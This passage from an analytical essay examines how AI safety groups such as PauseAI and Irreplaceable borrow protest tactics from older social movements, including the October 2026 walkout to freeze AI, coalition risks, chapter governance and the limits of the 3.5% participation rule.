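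Friends may also resemble each other in ways that an application form doesn't reveal, so this doesn't prove that friendship kept people from withdrawing. The Hong Kong experiment, in which students kept marching only if enough classmates had been invited too, makes that explanation more likely. McAdam and Ronnelle Paulsen later found that social ties can also hold people back. A volunteer whose colleagues find the subject embarrassing may stay home, which is one reason PauseAI wants its local groups to look ordinary.

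### Preparing for a surge

PauseAI uses Bill Moyer's four movement roles to explain how it divides work with ControlAI. Moyer drew on his experience in Martin Luther King's Chicago housing campaign and in protests against nuclear power. In 1978 he met organizers of an occupation at the Seabrook nuclear site in New Hampshire, where police had arrested more than 1,400 people the year before. The organizers had helped make nuclear power a national issue, but they were despondent because construction continued. Moyer concluded that activists often feel they have failed just as public opinion begins to shift.

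*Doing Democracy* (2001) applies Moyer's scheme to several movements, including civil rights and opposition to nuclear power. It is easy to fit a scheme to movements whose history is already known, so these cases don't show that groups lacking one of the four roles will stall. Moyer's warning about morale may be more useful to AI volunteers, who saw a surge of attention in September and still had no federal law by December.

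PauseAI expects change to come in bursts, drawing on Mark and Paul Engler's *This Is an Uprising* (2016), which calls such surges "moments of the whirlwind". The Englers argue that a movement needs trained people and simple ways to join before a surge happens. Their evidence is historical cases, including Birmingham in 1963 and Egypt in 2011. In Egypt, crowds brought down a president, but the young protesters who had started the uprising couldn't control what followed. A book like this is less likely to include groups that prepared for a surge that never came.

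The Englers think activists can help set off a surge through disruption and sacrifice. PauseAI has changed this part of the idea: it mostly waits for outside events and tries to be ready for them.

Jacob Coxon's resignation was such an event. Irreplaceable had launched only weeks earlier, but it was able to organize a national protest within six weeks because its partners had their own members and mailing lists. An AI group therefore doesn't have to do all the preparation itself.

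### The National Walkout to Freeze AI

The walkout took place on October 20, 2026. KQED reports that climate activists, civil rights leaders and national labor unions had founded Irreplaceable. Its demand, "Freeze AI Now", was for a halt to AI development while the public and Congress set rules. On its careers page, Irreplaceable says it wants federal policy that protects freedoms, shares AI's economic benefits and prevents dangerous superintelligence.

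The organizers' page, Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, listed 18 partners at first and later 22, including the youth climate group Sunrise Movement, Women's March, National Nurses United, Public Citizen, and Food & Water Watch. Humans in Control and Stop the AI Race were among the few partners that work mainly on AI. PauseAI US and ControlAI weren't on the list.

Students have often used walkouts, most famously in the global climate strike of September 20, 2019. An estimated 4 million people took part, according to The Nation's *Postcards From the Global Climate Strike* (2019). Irreplaceable also focused on campuses but invited people to walk out in their own towns too. A few days before the walkout, it listed 22 sites, 19 of them campuses, with details still "coming soon".

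According to KQED, rallies took place across 50 cities and campuses, but few head counts were reported. About two dozen people came to OpenAI's office in San Francisco. News 12's *Students across New York join nationwide ‘AI freeze’ walkout* (2026) reports dozens of students at SUNY Purchase and a walkout at Fordham University. Boston 25 News' *Boston-area college students plan walkout calling for freeze on AI development* (2026) describes plans for a mass walkout there, but it was published two days beforehand and so has no turnout figures.

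Nobody seems to have published a national total. If each of the 50 places drew 25 to 50 people, the total was 1,250 to 2,500. By comparison, more than a thousand students from four campuses joined a walkout against the National Guard's presence in Washington, according to Sunrise Movement's *Sunrise Hubs organize the largest student walkouts of Trump Presidency*. Reaching so many places was an achievement for a new group, but the AI walkout was probably small in most of them.

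The student walkout brought local news coverage but no reported response from OpenAI or Congress. One reason may be that students who leave a lecture do not disrupt an AI company's business. The Google employees who protested against Project Maven could at least threaten to stop doing work that Google needed.

Irreplaceable compared its walkout to June 12, 1982, when about a million people gathered in New York's Central Park to demand a freeze on nuclear weapons. It told supporters on its page that Washington and Moscow then "stepped back from the brink". That account omits the two years campaigners had spent winning votes in New England town meetings before the rally. It also omits that the House didn't pass a freeze resolution until 1983 and that the superpowers never adopted the freeze, though in 1987 they signed a treaty eliminating a whole class of missiles. Both the movement and changes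 in the Soviet leadership may have helped make the treaty possible. The town meetings are probably a better model for AI campaigners than the rally.

### Coalitions with other causes

The walkout's page opened with warnings of extinction from people in the AI industry, then turned to jobs, the climate and surveillance. The participants reporters quoted mostly talked about the second set of concerns. One student at SUNY Purchase worried about entry-level coding jobs, and another said people could no longer write a basic essay. In Boston, speakers expected to cover jobs, the economy, democracy, the environment and public safety, according to NewsRadio 560 WHYN's *Boston-Area College Students To Participate In Nationwide Demonstration On A-I Development* (2026).

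A freeze suits such a coalition because it offers something to everyone. A coder would keep her job a little longer, and fewer towns would get a data center. But most partners would settle for much less. A neighborhood may be satisfied if a developer builds somewhere else. Hollywood's writers ended their 2023 strike after winning contract limits on how studios could use AI, which didn't require anyone to stop training models. Parents might accept age checks. If Congress offered strong protection for children in return for blocking state laws on frontier AI, the groups worried about extinction could lose their allies quickly.

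AI safety groups could reduce this risk by agreeing in advance on one demand that no partner will trade away, such as preserving states' right to pass stronger laws. They also need to decide how politically broad they want their coalitions to be. Most of the walkout's partners lean left, so Humans in Control, which wants to work with both parties, may find it harder to recruit Republicans if it joins them.

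A joint statement can bring in a wider range of people than a march. AFP's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) describes how Steve Bannon, progressives, unions and faith groups endorsed 34 principles for AI in March 2026. Signers don't have to meet each other's members or agree on a bill, so a joint statement is weak evidence that they would campaign together.

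### PauseAI's rules for its chapters

PauseAI adopted a Federation Charter in the first half of 2026 to prevent newcomers with other grievances from pulling the movement away from its focus on extinction risk. Each chapter accepts a shared mission, values, public positions, messaging guidance and a code of conduct. Chapters can add to these but not contradict them, and they decide almost everything else themselves. Local groups refer regional press requests to their national chapter, which passes important ones to the central team.

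The main penalty is losing the PauseAI name, which chapters use under a licence that the central organization can revoke. PauseAI also wants to own chapters' web domains and social media accounts so that a breakaway chapter can't keep the audience, but it hadn't finished arranging this by mid-2026.

Extinction Rebellion chose a looser structure, in which anyone who followed its ten principles could act in its name. In October 2019, despite objections from many members, some activists climbed onto a London Underground train at rush hour, and angry commuters dragged them down. PauseAI's rules would let it expel a chapter that did something similar, but only after the action had made the news. The rules also don't apply to PauseAI US, which is outside the federation.

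A commenter on da Rui and Fournes's article relayed a different worry, that industry could take over a mass movement and use the resulting regulation to entrench itself. Da Rui replied that this is a danger mainly for a shapeless crowd with no clear demand, such as Occupy Wall Street. A director of PauseAI Australia recalled that a volunteer in the federation had proposed ethical investment guidelines that would take AI risk into account. Within minutes, a representative of another chapter, who had worked on climate, warned that companies could exploit the idea and gave examples from greenwashing. This is one insider's anecdote, but it shows how experience from an older movement can help.

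### Candidate pledges and citizens' assemblies

Before France's municipal elections of March 2026, PauseAI France asked candidates to sign AI safety pledges. American climate groups, including Sunrise, had earlier asked candidates to pledge to refuse money from the fossil fuel industry. Anyone could check that pledge against donation records, but a mayor's pledge on AI safety is harder to check because mayors have no power over frontier models.

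The French campaign got national press coverage, but da Rui and Fournes don't say how many candidates signed. The pledges could still matter later, because delegates from municipal councils make up about 95% of the electors who choose France's senators, and presidential candidates need 500 endorsements from elected officials, most of whom are mayors. A chapter that keeps in touch with its signers could ask them to raise AI when they vote for senators or endorse a presidential candidate.

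Pull the Plug's demand for a citizens' assembly on AI resembles the third of Extinction Rebellion's original demands, which asked the British government to be led by such an assembly on climate. Earlier assemblies have had very different results. Ireland's assembly on abortion led to a 2018 referendum that changed the constitution. In France, President Macron promised to pass on the climate convention's proposals "without filter", but his government weakened or dropped many of them. The convention's 150 members later gave the government's response an average score of about three out of ten.

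Pull The Plug says it will set up its own assembly if the government prefers to listen to lobbyists. That could attract news coverage and produce some thoughtful recommendations, but ministers could ignore them even more easily than Macron did. The London march of February 2026 ended with what its organizers called a citizens' assembly. According to da Rui and Fournes, people who had come because of AI's present harms ended up supporting a pause. But they had chosen to join a protest, while a real assembly draws its members by lot. A group chosen that way might reject a pause, so a campaign that wants one takes a risk by asking for a binding decision.

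### Where the borrowed methods fit badly

The Montgomery bus boycott worked partly because Black residents, who suffered daily under segregation, were also most of the bus company's passengers. They had a personal reason to stay off the buses for over a year, and their absence cost the company money. The extinction that AI safety groups warn about has not yet harmed anyone. Some people have already lost work to AI or seen a chatbot harm their child, but they form several separate communities that want different remedies.

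Da Rui and Fournes accept that much of the public may see AI safety as a cause pursued for future generations. They say that movements of people defending their own interests have generally done better, and they expect AI safety to become such a movement as people realize they are in danger themselves. The surge in September makes this more plausible. But people who believe that AI may kill them within ten years can still feel that paying their rent is more urgent.

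Most places also have no AI company office to picket. Civil rights activists could sit at a segregated lunch counter in almost any southern town, but frontier AI companies have offices in only a few cities, so a volunteer in Nebraska has to travel or protest outside something loosely connected to them. Data centers are the main exception. *The People vs. AI* (Chow and Booth, 2026) describes nearly 200 Virginia activists from both parties gathering to oppose them. Neighbors can attend a planning hearing and stop a data center from being built, though the company may only move it to another county.

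Time is the hardest problem. In Waging Nonviolence's *Where is the AI safety movement?* (2025), Social Change Lab, a nonprofit that studies protest, noted that the climate movement organized for decades before the mass protests of 2018 and 2019. It also listed five things that movements need: grievances, a trigger event, leaders with a compelling story, resources, and a political opening. In mid-2025, it thought AI's risks felt too abstract and no trigger had come. By the end of 2026, there had been a trigger and probably a political opening, but resources were still short. Campaigners who expect superintelligence within a few years also can't spend decades building local groups.

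### The 3.5% figure

Activists looking for a target sometimes quote a rule that no movement fails once 3.5% of the population takes part. It comes from the political scientist Erica Chenoweth, who, with Maria Stephan, had compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns from 1900 to 2006. Chenoweth noticed that none had failed after peak participation reached that share. The table shows what the rule would mean for AI campaigners, using rounded populations. The figure for the "No Kings" protests against President Trump comes from The Nation's *Views From the “No Kings” Protests* (2025).

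| Protest or threshold | People | Share of the country's population |
|---|---|---|
| London march for a pause, November 2026 | 1,000, by PauseAI's count | 0.001% |
| Nuclear freeze rally, New York, 1982 | About 1 million | 0.4% |
| "No Kings" protests, October 2025 | Over 7 million | 2% |
| The 3.5% threshold in Britain today | About 2.4 million | 3.5% |
| The 3.5% threshold in the United States today | About 12 million | 3.5% |

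The figure shouldn't be applied to policy campaigns, because every campaign in the data was trying to overthrow a government, end an occupation or win independence. A ruler needs soldiers, officials and workers to obey, and a protest of millions includes many of those workers and the soldiers' relatives. A democratic government can ignore a march on AI policy and still function normally. Policy campaigns can also win with far fewer people, as when Encode helped to pass SB 53 without a mass protest.

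Even for revolutions, the 3.5% figure only describes past campaigns. Few ever reached it, and those that did probably had broad support already, so their size may have been partly a sign of their strength rather than its cause. In 2020, Chenoweth reported two exceptions, Brunei in 1962 and Bahrain in 2011, and cautioned against treating the figure as a law.

### PauseAI's reply

PauseAI responds to the shortage of time by arguing that it doesn't have to create concern about AI, because polls show that most people are already worried. Da Rui and Fournes say that the movement is limited by its capacity to take in and train people. If they are right, a group could grow much faster than the climate movement did, since it could skip most of the work of persuading people.

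McAdam's finding partly supports these methods. Nearly everyone who applied for Freedom Summer believed in it, and experience and friends helped determine who went. But applicants had already filled in a long form and offered to spend a summer in Mississippi, a much greater commitment than telling a pollster that AI is moving too fast. PauseAI's closest equivalent is its volunteer applicants, a far smaller group than the people who worry about AI.
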